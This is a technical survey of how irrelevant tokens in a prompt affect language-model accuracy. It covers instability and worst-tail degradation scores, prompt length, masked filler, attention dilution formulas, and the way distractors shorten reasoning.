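OpenAI's gpt-5.5 had the lowest INS and WTD on MMLU-Pro. With reasoning switched off, it answered 80.2% of the questions correctly, and adding pseudo-words changed this average by only 0.3 points. Its predecessor, gpt-5.4, had almost the same accuracy without pseudo-words, 81.2%, but its WTD was more than twice as high. On GPQA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and gpt-oss-120b had lower WTDs than gpt-5.5, but with only 190 questions, the differences between the three models are well within the margin of error.

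Mistral-Large-3 had the highest WTD on three of the four benchmarks. Its WTD of 53.2% on GPQA means a typical question in the tail might fall from 80% correct to 27%. The 95% interval for the corresponding split-sample value is 40.0 to 74.8, so even the low end is a severe loss.

Changes like these barely showed in the averages. For gpt-4.1, mean accuracy changed by less than 1 point on every benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, the largest drop among the OpenAI models was 2.1 points, for gpt-5.4 without reasoning.

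INS and WTD can also rank models differently. Google's gemini-3.1-fl had the highest INS on GPQA, but its WTD was less than half of Mistral's. Only INS includes improvements, so the pseudo-words may have helped Gemini on many of the questions where its results changed. Small losses spread over many questions could also explain the difference.

These scores apply to one length and one kind of distractor, and both choices affect the results.

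### Which questions change

The affected questions differ from model to model. Zhang and colleagues correlated the per-question changes for every pair of models and found correlations near zero. If gpt-5.4 starts to get a question wrong after 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is hardly more likely to start getting that question wrong than any other.

Noisy measurements could have hidden a real similarity between models, so the researchers checked how repeatable each model's changes were. They split the answers at random and correlated the changes in one half with those in the other. This correlation was highest on MMLU-Pro, where it averaged 0.73, with values between 0.60 and 0.87. The averages for HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.62, so each model has a fairly repeatable set of sensitive questions. On MMLU-Pro, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would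 still have appeared as at least 0.22.

A tester therefore cannot use a list of fragile questions compiled with one model to predict failures in another. Removing badly worded questions from a benchmark would not solve the problem either, since a flaw in the question should affect several models at once.

The model's uncertainty better predicts how much its accuracy will change. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as s_i0(1 − s_i0), which is largest when the model is right half the time without a distractor. They calculated uncertainty and the change in accuracy from separate answers so that a lucky run of baseline answers wouldn't affect both. The rank correlation between uncertainty and the squared change was 0.21, which is moderate given their estimate that sampling noise limits it to about 0.43. Uncertainty barely predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall.

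A uniform shift in log-odds would affect uncertain questions most, but too weakly to explain this link. If a distractor shifts the log-odds of a correct answer by a small amount η, accuracy changes by about η s(1 − s), where s is the accuracy without the distractor. The researchers estimated a common shift of −0.19, which would lower accuracy by about 4.8 points on a question at 50% and 0.9 points on a question at 95%. When they simulated experiments in which every question received this shift, the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04. The pseudo-words must therefore have affected some uncertain questions much more strongly than a uniform shift would.

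Other disturbances also mainly change uncertain answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) rearranged the options in multiple-choice questions and found that answers changed mostly where the two leading options had similar probabilities. In a typical case, a random question whose answer changed had a smaller gap between these probabilities than a random question whose answer stayed the same 85% of the time. In Rane's experiment, where the prompts did not change, a similar measure of the gap between the leading tokens distinguished tasks whose answers changed from stable ones 89% of the time. Some of the changes in a distractor test are therefore ones that almost any disturbance could have caused.

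### How the answers go wrong

Zhang and colleagues also examined what kinds of mistakes the wrong answers contained. For each question with a large change, they made five random pairs, each with a correct answer from the better condition and a wrong answer from the worse one. They then had gpt-5.5 classify the error in each pair as solving the wrong problem, relying on a wrong fact, applying a wrong rule, making a wrong calculation, or something else.

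Their four examples come from gpt-5.4 without reasoning, and in two of them the model answered correctly only with the pseudo-words. One question asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. Without a distractor the model chose Z, which is not a vowel, and with the pseudo-words it correctly chose E. The other asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss on a saw with $13 in direct costs and $10 in overhead. The model correctly left out the overhead and answered $13 only when the prompt included the pseudo-words.

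In the other two examples, the pseudo-words led the model to a wrong answer. Asked which team came second in its Champions League group in 2018–19, the model correctly named Liverpool, but it changed its answer to Napoli when the pseudo-words were included. Asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 with the pseudo-words included, it answered 19 instead of 20.

The two responses to the calculation question differ less than their grades suggest. Without the pseudo-words, the response began with 19, then worked out the sum and corrected itself to 20. The grader marked this correct because it scored the final answer. Had it scored the first answer in each response, both would have been wrong and there would have been no change in score. A tester should therefore use the same rule for extracting answers in both conditions and report it.

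### When accuracy is already low or high

A model that gives few correct answers without pseudo-words has few to lose when they are added. On HLE, gpt-4.1 was right only 3.8% of the time without pseudo-words and 3.6% with them. Its corrected INS was 1.0 on HLE and 4.3 on MMLU-Pro, which makes it look about four times as stable on HLE, the harder test.

The largest possible INS depends on the accuracy in both conditions. If A_0 and A_c are the average accuracies without and with distractors, in percent, then

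INS ≤ A_0 + A_c and INS ≤ (100 − A_0) + (100 − A_c)

The change on a question cannot exceed the sum of its two accuracies, which gives the first limit, or the sum of its two error rates, which gives the second. For gpt-4.1 the limit is 7.4 points on HLE and 44 points on MMLU-Pro. Its INS is about 14% of the limit on HLE and 10% on MMLU-Pro, so by this measure it is slightly less stable on HLE. Dividing by the limit is a rough adjustment, but it shows why raw INS values from an easy benchmark and a very hard one are not comparable.

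Guessing also complicates scoring on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses among four options is right about 25% of the time, so its score on a question may rise or fall as its guesses change, even though it never knew the answer.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that competence at a task is the main cause of robustness on it, and that robustness tends to increase as models approach a perfect score. Some of this follows from the limits above, since a model that scores 98% in both conditions can have an INS of at most 4 points. But competence doesn't fully explain robustness, because gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.4 without reasoning were about equally accurate on MMLU-Pro and had WTDs of 10.0 and 26.2.

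### Reasoning before answering

Models that work through a problem before answering are considerably more stable. When Zhang and colleagues raised gpt-5.4's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes before its answer, from none to low, its INS and WTD on MMLU-Pro fell sharply, close to those of gpt-5.5. At low effort, the model used an average of 129 reasoning tokens, and its accuracy without a distractor rose from 81.2% to 87.9%. Raising the effort further helped less, and going from medium to high did not lower WTD for either model. At high effort, gpt-5.4 no longer made most of its calculation errors, but it still often solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

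The researchers saw a similar effect in gpt-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning mode, when they asked it to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting).

| Benchmark | INS without | INS with chain-of-thought | WTD without | WTD with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| GPQA | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| HLE | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

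The gains were largest on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, where a model can often catch a mistake by working through the steps. SimpleQA asks for recalled facts, which are harder to check by writing more. The small change on HLE is hard to interpret because the model got few questions right in either case.

Romanou and colleagues found that chain-of-thought helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 much less. Their changes to the prompt lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without chain-of-thought and by 2.38 points with it. But these changes were typing errors, missing common words and extra spaces between words, which all alter the wording of the question. Pseudo-words placed before a question leave it intact, so a model that restates the question as it works can still start from the right text. The two experiments also used different scores, and a small drop in average accuracy is weak evidence about INS.

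Distractors can also change how much a model reasons. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 2,041 reasoning tokens per MMLU-Pro question without pseudo-words and 1,631 with them, a 20% drop, while its accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. At the same effort setting, gpt-5.4 wrote slightly more with the pseudo-words than without.

### Changes during training

To see when the instability arises, Zhang and colleagues tested open-weight models on 500 questions from MMLU (the older, four-option version of MMLU-Pro) with the 1,000-token pseudo-word text. They used the probability that the model assigned to the correct option's letter as its accuracy on each question, instead of sampling answers. This method has no sampling noise, so they did not subtract a noise floor, and the scores are not directly comparable with those of the eight models above.

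For two model families, the researchers compared the base model, which has learned to predict text, with the version its developer trained further to follow instructions and answer users.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 72.5 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.8 | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| gemma-4-12B (base) | 58.5 | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| gemma-4-12B-it | 78.5 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

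This post-training raised INS and WTD in both families. It made the gemma model 20 points more accurate but raised its WTD from 24.5 to 40.7, even though the model's average accuracy hardly changed when the pseudo-words came first. It also changed which questions were sensitive. The per-question changes of the two gemma versions had a correlation of 0.01, no higher than between unrelated models.

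Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, which made it possible to track how INS and WTD changed. Both rose gradually during pretraining, as the model learned to answer the questions. They rose steeply at the start of midtraining, a later phase with more carefully selected data, and then settled at lower values. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, barely changed its accuracy but substantially increased its instability. Direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, raised both accuracy and instability.

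The midtraining data also seem to matter. Three checkpoints started from the same pretrained model, whose accuracy was 25.4%, about the level of guessing, and whose WTD was 17.7. After midtraining mainly on general text and question answering, accuracy was 44.9% and WTD was 20.0. After midtraining on mathematics, code and reasoning, accuracy was similar, at 43.1%, but WTD was lower, at 16.1. The final, more balanced mixture produced the highest accuracy, 47.4%, and the highest WTD, 22.1. With one run per mixture, these differences are suggestive at best.

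The rise after post-training may partly reflect how confident the models are. A model that spreads its probability fairly evenly over the options loses perhaps 10 points on a question when its preferred option changes, while one that puts 95% on its choice loses about 90. If post-training makes the probabilities more extreme, INS and WTD can rise even if the number of changed answers stays the same. A flip rate for the preferred option would help to distinguish this from a rise in changed answers.

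### Results from later tests

The eight models in the main comparison date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones could score differently. The more recent tests use other kinds of text and other scores, so their results can't simply be added to the table.

The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* includes a test similar to adding irrelevant tokens, although the commercial models it covers are older. Romanou and colleagues put spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt and recorded the drop in accuracy for the most harmful variant, averaged over six benchmarks. The drop was 0.8 points for GPT-5 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, but 16.5 for Qwen-8b and 21.6 for Llama3.1-8b. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models more than any other alteration did, so such tokens can also affect a leaderboard based on averages. The researchers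 ran each condition once and note that they cannot separate sampling variation from the effect of the prompt. Choosing the worst variant also makes the drop look larger.

In November 2026, Liu reported that four of five small open models could still look up a code in the prompt with 97% to 100% accuracy when neutral filler was added. These averages are reassuring, but the task is very easy and the results don't include INS or WTD.

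*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a description of an 80-billion-parameter model from the same month, reports far larger losses. The model answered factual questions after four worked examples, either with or without documents. Documents that were related to the test question but did not contain the answer, known as hard negatives, lowered the score by 30–40% relative to the score without documents. At a baseline of 50%, that would be a loss of 15 to 20 points. The documents in the four worked examples did contain the answers, which may have encouraged the model to look for an answer in the test documents too. After further training on question-and-answer examples with irrelevant context, the relative loss fell to 10%.

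## How the effect depends on prompt length

Adding tokens to a prompt changes several things at once. The model's attention is spread over more tokens. If the new tokens come between the evidence and the question, they increase the distance between the two. Everything after the new tokens moves to a later position. The model also has to process the content of the added text, even if it is only spaces. A loss of accuracy in a longer prompt can come from any of these changes, and experiments with conflicting results on length mostly differ in which changes they held fixed.

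| Layout | Competitors for attention | Distance from evidence to question | Position of the question | Visible added content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler before the evidence and question | More | Same | Later | Yes |
| Filler between evidence and question | More | Longer | Later | Yes |
| Masked filler between evidence and question | Same | Longer | Later | None |
| Repeated copies of the evidence | More | Short for the nearest copy | Later | Nothing new |

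Distance and absolute position sound alike, but most current models treat them differently. These models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position before comparing them. The attention score then depends only on what the two tokens contain and on the distance m between them. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, write the score as

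S(m) = Re Σ_n z_n e^(i m ω_n)

where the complex numbers z_n come from the query and the key, each ω_n is a speed of rotation, and Re takes the real part. With the settings of Llama 3, the fastest component turns more than 5,215 times over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn.

In a RoPE model, absolute position has no direct effect on attention scores, which depend on the distances between tokens. Moving a whole prompt 10,000 positions later changes none of these distances, so the scores stay the same. Adding filler at the start of a prompt does lengthen the distance between the marker that opens the prompt and the text after the filler, because the marker stays where it was.

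Wu and colleagues show that distance can directly change which of two keys an attention head scores higher, even when both keys are equally far from the query. In their illustration, "France" scores higher than "chair" for the query "country" at distance zero, but lower at some longer distance.

### Attention dilution

Attention dilution is the fall in attention on relevant tokens as more tokens compete for a fixed total. A simple case shows how fast it happens. Suppose that only one earlier token matters, and that its attention score (the number that goes into the softmax) is g higher than the score s of each of n distractor tokens. The weight of the relevant token is then

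α = e^(s+g) / (e^(s+g) + n e^s) = e^g / (e^g + n)

The odds α / (1 − α) equal e^g / n, so doubling the number of distractors halves the odds. Solving for the gap gives

g = ln n + ln(α / (1 − α))

To hold the weight constant, g therefore has to rise by ln 10, or about 2.3, each time n grows tenfold.

| Distractor tokens (n) | Weight of the relevant token at g = 8 | Gap needed for a weight of 75% |
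|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 3% | 12.6 |

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a more general version in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*. If at least m distractors have attention scores within Δ of the relevant token's score, the relevant token's weight is at most 1 / (1 + m e^(−Δ)), whatever the other tokens score. The paper also points out that writing intermediate steps does not fix the problem by itself. The model generates each new token using the same attention heads, so the token can pass on only as much of the evidence as those heads attended to.

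The gap g cannot grow without limit in a trained model, because the weights are fixed. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) gives a bound for vectors of length at most 1. If σ is the largest factor by which the head's query-key matrix can stretch a vector, every score lies between −σ and σ, so g is at most 2σ. Once n is well above e^(2σ), no token can receive nearly all of the attention.

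One remedy is to scale up the scores as the prompt gets longer. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies every score by s ln n, where s is now a scaling constant. In the simple case above, the weight becomes approximately 1 / (1 + n^(1−sg)), which rises with n if sg is above 1. But *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that different heads need different amounts of scaling. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right rate depends on how many competitors score close to the top. Earlier analyses found rates ranging from √(ln n) to (ln n)².

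### Limits of the one-head picture

The formula describes one attention head at one position, with distractors that all have the same score. In practice their scores differ, and a few high-scoring tokens can matter more than thousands of low-scoring ones. A model also has many heads and layers, so a fact that gets little weight in one head may still affect the answer through another.

A lower attention weight does not necessarily change what a layer passes on. If the distractors' value vectors are close to zero, dilution shortens the head's output without changing its direction, and the layer's normalisation step can restore the length. *Exposing Attention Glitches* makes this point about its own dilution result. The restoration is only partial when the residual stream already contains other material, because the shortened output is then a smaller part of the total.

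Liu measured how closely errors in the code-lookup task track attention to the sentence stating the code, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." For each model, Liu chose the eight attention heads that attended most to this sentence in a short prompt, then recorded their average attention to it in longer prompts. Across 126,473 trials with five small models, the logarithm of this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variance in how far the log-probability of the correct code dropped. The logarithm of prompt length explained only 2% to 8%.

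Most of that correlation comes from prompts that also gave a different code for the same word, and a conflicting code is misleading evidence, not a distractor. In prompts without a conflicting code, where the losses were small, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. Liu also did not manipulate attention, so the correlation does not prove that dilution caused the errors.

The loss was also far from proportional to the fall in attention. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it stayed near zero until attention on the evidence fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. In the one-head formula, a weight of 0.35 on the evidence against 32,768 equal distractors requires a gap of about 9.8. A model with that gap would lose much of its attention on the evidence in a long prompt and still answer correctly.

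### From ten pseudo-word tokens to ten thousand

Zhang and colleagues repeated their MMLU-Pro experiment with pseudo-word contexts of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Ten tokens, or roughly three pseudo-words, were enough to produce measurable instability (INS) and worst-tail degradation (WTD). This suggests that dilution is not the whole explanation, because dilution alone would give such a short distractor almost no effect.

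Ten equal distractors take only 0.3% of a head's attention at g = 8, so something other than their number must be involved. It could be the strangeness of the text or the layout, since the pseudo-words are in a separate message that the baseline prompt does not have. A control with a short, ordinary sentence in that message would help distinguish these explanations.

Longer contexts generally did more harm, but not in proportion to their length. WTD stopped rising after 100 tokens for gpt-5.5 but was still rising at 10,000 for gpt-5.4, so the scores in the previous section may understate how much a longer context would harm gpt-5.4. A single length is a poor basis for comparing models, because two models can have similar scores at 10 tokens and very different scores at 10,000.

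Length also changed which questions were affected.

| Lengths compared | gpt-5.4 | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 tokens | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 10 and 10,000 tokens | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Each value is the correlation between the per-question changes in accuracy at the two lengths. Sampling noise lowers these correlations somewhat but cannot explain the fall to 0.08. The split-half figures for the 10,000-token test imply that two full repetitions at that length should correlate at about 0.84 for gpt-5.4 and 0.77 for gpt-5.5. If Zhang and colleagues used the same baseline answers at every length, chance errors in the baseline would have raised the correlations.

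For gpt-5.4, three pseudo-words disturb mostly different questions than several thousand do, so a long context does not simply amplify the effect of a short one. A developer who expects 10,000 tokens of tool output in each prompt therefore has to test at about that length, even though a test with a short prefix would be cheaper.

### Does length alone do harm?

Adding pseudo-words changes a prompt's content as well as its length, so the sweep cannot show whether length alone matters. *Same Task, More Tokens* (February 2024) was an early attempt to separate the two. It used true-or-false questions that required combining two facts, such as that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. Each fact opened a short paragraph, and irrelevant text extended the prompt from about 250 tokens to 3,000. Average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fell from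 0.92 to 0.68. Guessing gives 0.5, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over chance.

Accuracy fell with length for all five models even when the prompt contained no irrelevant text. In this condition, the prompt alternated copies of the two relevant paragraphs until it reached the target length, so the evidence was always nearby. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the drop was smaller than with irrelevant padding. In most models, padding with passages from unrelated books lowered accuracy more than padding with paragraphs from other questions of the same type. Separating the two key paragraphs with filler produced a very large drop.

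In October 2025, Du and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length on tasks where they could check that the model had found the evidence. To check this, they asked the model in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With about 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy on these problems was 24.2% lower than in the short version.

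Replacing the essays with spaces generally made the drop in performance smaller but did not eliminate it. With 30,000 space tokens, Llama's score fell 48% on a task that involved summing three variables from a list of 50, and Mistral-7B's fell 30% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In the paper's algebra example, the model restated that x2 equals 100 and then concluded that x2 was unknown.

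Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. GPT-4o still got every variable sum right with 30,000 spaces in the prompt, and lost 1.0 point on MMLU but 7.0 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K.

To keep the distance between the evidence and the question short, Du and colleagues moved the spaces to before the evidence. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Both models use RoPE, which makes attention scores depend on the relative distance between tokens, so moving the whole problem later in the prompt would not by itself change the scores between its tokens. The drop in accuracy must come mainly from attention to the spaces themselves, or from the greater distance to the start of the prompt.

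In their last experiment they masked the filler. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, but the question kept the position number that it would have had after the filler. Nothing was left to compete for attention, and accuracy fell anyway:

| Task | Llama without filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral without filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
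| Variable sums | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Du and colleagues concluded that input length alone lowers performance, even without distraction. Llama's HumanEval results count against reading the masked results this way, because it lost 50.0 points with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible spaces. If masking only removed a source of harm, it should not have made the result worse.

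#### The reply: masking leaves a gap

In November 2026, Liu argued that masking filler tokens is the wrong way to simulate a longer prompt. Models are trained on text in which every position contains a visible token, so they have never processed a prompt with thousands of missing positions between the evidence and the question. The theory of Wu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the masking experiment, suggests one way this gap could hurt performance, since distance alone can change which tokens an attention head weights most heavily.

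Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on the secret-code task with 32,768 tokens of filler, made up of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The model's accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 when it could see the filler and 0.48 to 0.54 when a mask hid it. With random numbers as the masked filler, accuracy fell from 0.93 at 8,000 tokens to 0.73 at 24,000 and 0.52 at 32,000. Masking reduced the log-probability of the correct code by 0.1 to 0.4 for the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with a median of 1.20 for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens.

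For comparison, Liu filled the same positions with other statements about secret codes, some of which gave the wrong code for the same word. Accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Because these statements contradict the evidence, the drop is not a good measure of the effect of irrelevant tokens, but it shows that the task is hard enough for a model to fail.

Looking up a code is still much easier than the problems that Du and colleagues used, and Liu's own results suggest that this matters. Their masking effect reappeared when Liu tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 MMLU questions, with losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liu also compared several kinds of filler on MMLU at 4,096 tokens:

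| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked | 53.9% |
| Visible whitespace | 36.0% |

Whitespace reduced performance by far the most, although Du and colleagues chose it as the least distracting filler. It had no such effect at 2,048 tokens. Thousands of spaces in a row are probably as unfamiliar to a model as a gap in the positions, so whitespace is not a neutral way to test the effect of length either.

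The two studies are compatible if their claims are limited to what each one tested. Du and colleagues showed that two open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters solve problems less well after 30,000 spaces, even if the evidence is next to the question, and that a long positional gap is harmful by itself. They did not show that the length of ordinary irrelevant text is harmful, because their essays also added content. Liu showed that one 1.5-billion-parameter model can find a sentence among 32,000 tokens of neutral text with almost no loss. Testing visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens would settle the dispute for harder questions, but Liu did not run that test.

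#### Longer prompts in other tasks

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many short items to process in one prompt and padded each item with irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue." The padding increased the average item length from about 136 tokens to 326, but success rates stayed broadly similar when the number of items was the same.

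Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put GSM8K problems into prompts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. When the problem came last, after thousands of tokens of other solved problems, the nine models they tested answered 86% to 100% correctly at every length. Even Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% at 8,000 tokens and 94% at 64,000. With 50 problems per condition, the test could have missed a loss of a few points, but it would probably have detected one as large as Du and colleagues found with spaces.

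Position made a large difference in the same experiment. When the problem was in the middle of the prompt, between other problems, Qwen2.5-7B got almost none right at any length. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost at most 4. Much of the harm seems to come from models solving the wrong problem. Among the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal end-position accuracy. The surrounding problems are hard negatives, so the result applies to irrelevant tokens only by analogy. It does show that the effect of length can depend on position, since a longer prompt did little harm when the question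 came last but a great deal when it was in the middle.

Longer prompts may reduce accuracy more on tasks that combine several facts. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, extended contexts from 256 to 2,048 tokens with unrelated passages from the same dataset. The accuracy of gpt-4.1 fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, where answers draw on several documents, but only from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where each answer comes from a single passage. They suggest that attention on the evidence falls in proportion to its share of the tokens, and that the loss compounds with each fact needed. The longer context would then cut that attention to an eighth. If accuracy fell in proportion to attention, both scores would have dropped much further, even without compounding. The added passages also resemble the evidence, so the experiment does not isolate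 the effect of length.

### Shorter reasoning in longer prompts

Prompt length can also affect an answer by changing how much a model reasons before giving it. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before 400 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. All five reasoning models wrote less before answering and were less accurate.

| Model | Accuracy without extract | Accuracy with extract | Change in reasoning tokens |
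|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | −21% |

Longer extracts shortened the reasoning more. On MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, an extract of a few hundred tokens could cut the length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer extracts cut it by about half. In repeated runs on 30 of the Olympiad problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones, apparently because the model can check less on easy problems and still answer correctly.

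With the Shakespeare extract in the prompt, the model's reasoning was shorter, mostly because it wrote less after finding an answer. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning on MATH-500, the part before the first candidate answer was 12.4% shorter with the extract, and the part after it was 36.1% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning for signs that the extract had confused the model, and found only brief remarks that the text was irrelevant.

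A resampling experiment separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of the reasoning so far. The researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens in 21% of cases without irrelevant text, 26% with 128 irrelevant tokens, and 46% with 16,000. Words that often introduce a check, such as "wait" and "alternatively", also became rarer. The researchers also asked the model to rate its confidence in partial solutions it had written without irrelevant text in the prompt. It gave the highest rating to 62.0% of them when no irrelevant text was added and to 90.4% when 16,000 tokens were added. Since the reasoning was the same, the added text must have changed the model's confidence directly.

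Other experiments show that the effect is not universal. Zhang and colleagues found that pseudo-words cut gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by 20% with almost no change in accuracy. For gpt-5.5 at high effort, the average went from 522 reasoning tokens to 516. Their MMLU-Pro questions needed far less reasoning than Olympiad problems, so there was less checking for the models to skip, and pseudo-words are a very different kind of text from a play.

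Shorter reasoning also explains only part of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model further on examples that included irrelevant text. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare cut its reasoning on MATH-500 from 2,671 tokens to 1,908 and its accuracy from 94.5% to 91.4%. Afterwards, the reasoning hardly shortened (from 2,869 tokens to 2,806), but accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. In another experiment, they had Gemma 4 reason about the Olympiad problems with the extract in its prompt, then added an instruction to the end of that reasoning, telling it to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% if the extract stayed in the prompt, and to 71.8% if they removed it.

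## How the effect depends on which tokens are added

Distractors of the same length can affect a model very differently. Pseudo-words contain nothing that a model could mistake for an answer, but unrelated web pages contain names, dates and numbers that it could, and hard negatives can repeat the wording of the evidence hundreds of times. Experiments measure the effect of content by changing it while keeping the length roughly fixed.

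### Pseudo-words, web pages and earlier questions

Zhang and colleagues tested gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA with four kinds of context. Three were 10,000 tokens long: pseudo-words, random tokens and educational web pages. The fourth was a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. These conversations were probably shorter than the other contexts, since gpt-5.4's answers to MMLU-Pro questions average 142 tokens.

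All four kinds of added tokens produced instability (INS) and worst-tail degradation (WTD) on both benchmarks. The earlier questions produced the highest INS on both, probably because their format closely resembles the task's. They are also the hardest of the four to call irrelevant, because they show the model what kind of question to expect and how it has been answering.

The ranking by WTD reversed between the benchmarks, with pseudo-words highest on MMLU-Pro and lowest on SimpleQA. This may be because the two benchmarks produce different kinds of error. When pseudo-words lowered accuracy on an MMLU-Pro question, 62% of the new errors were wrong calculations, which almost any disturbance might cause. On SimpleQA, 96% were wrong facts. Web pages and real words, unlike pseudo-words, can supply names that compete with the correct fact. No experiment has tested this explanation.

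The researchers tested whether different contexts affect the same questions by correlating the per-question changes in accuracy for each pair of context types. The average correlation was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro (95% interval 0.28 to 0.46) and 0.24 on SimpleQA (0.16 to 0.33). Correlations between different models were close to zero, so which questions are affected seems to depend more on the model than on the kind of text added.

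As with the correlations between prompt lengths, sampling noise lowers these values, but a shared set of baseline answers would raise them. Two full repetitions of the pseudo-word test would correlate at about 0.61 on SimpleQA and 0.84 on MMLU-Pro. If all four comparisons used the same baseline answers, those answers would contribute half of the noise, and this shared noise alone would produce a correlation of about 0.08 on MMLU-Pro and 0.19 on SimpleQA. The overlap on MMLU-Pro is too large for shared noise to explain, but shared noise could explain most of the overlap on SimpleQA.

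In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the average correlation between context types was 0.70. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher value to reading this model's answer probabilities directly, which avoids sampling noise. Noise can't explain the whole difference, because it would lower a true correlation of 0.70 on MMLU-Pro only to about 0.59. The smaller model, the shorter contexts of 1,000 tokens or the easier questions must also contribute.

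Even a correlation of 0.70 leaves about half the variance unexplained. So to find out which questions a model will get wrong when the prompt contains web pages, a developer has to test it with web pages.

### When attention scores differ

The dilution formula in the previous section gave every distractor token the same attention score. In a real attention head the scores vary, which makes dilution worse because the softmax exponentiates them. A score 2 above the average adds far more weight than a score 2 below it removes.

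Suppose that the distractor scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the relevant token scores g above their average. The average of e^Z for a normal variable Z with mean zero is e^(σ²/2), so the relevant token's weight becomes approximately

α ≈ e^g / (e^g + n e^(σ²/2))

With σ = 2, the extra factor is e², or about 7.4, so 1,000 distractors with varied scores have about the same effect as 7,400 with equal scores. At g = 8, this cuts the relevant token's weight from 75% to about 29%. The exact weight depends on the scores drawn and would usually fall between 25% and 34%.

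In this example, half of the expected total competition comes from about 23 of the 1,000 distractors, the 2.3% that score more than two standard deviations above the average.

A single distractor can matter even more if it scores as high as the relevant token. Starting again from 1,000 equal distractors and g = 8:

| Tokens added | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1,000 more of the same distractors | 60% |
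| One token that scores as high as the relevant one | 43% |
| Five tokens that score as high as the relevant one | 16% |

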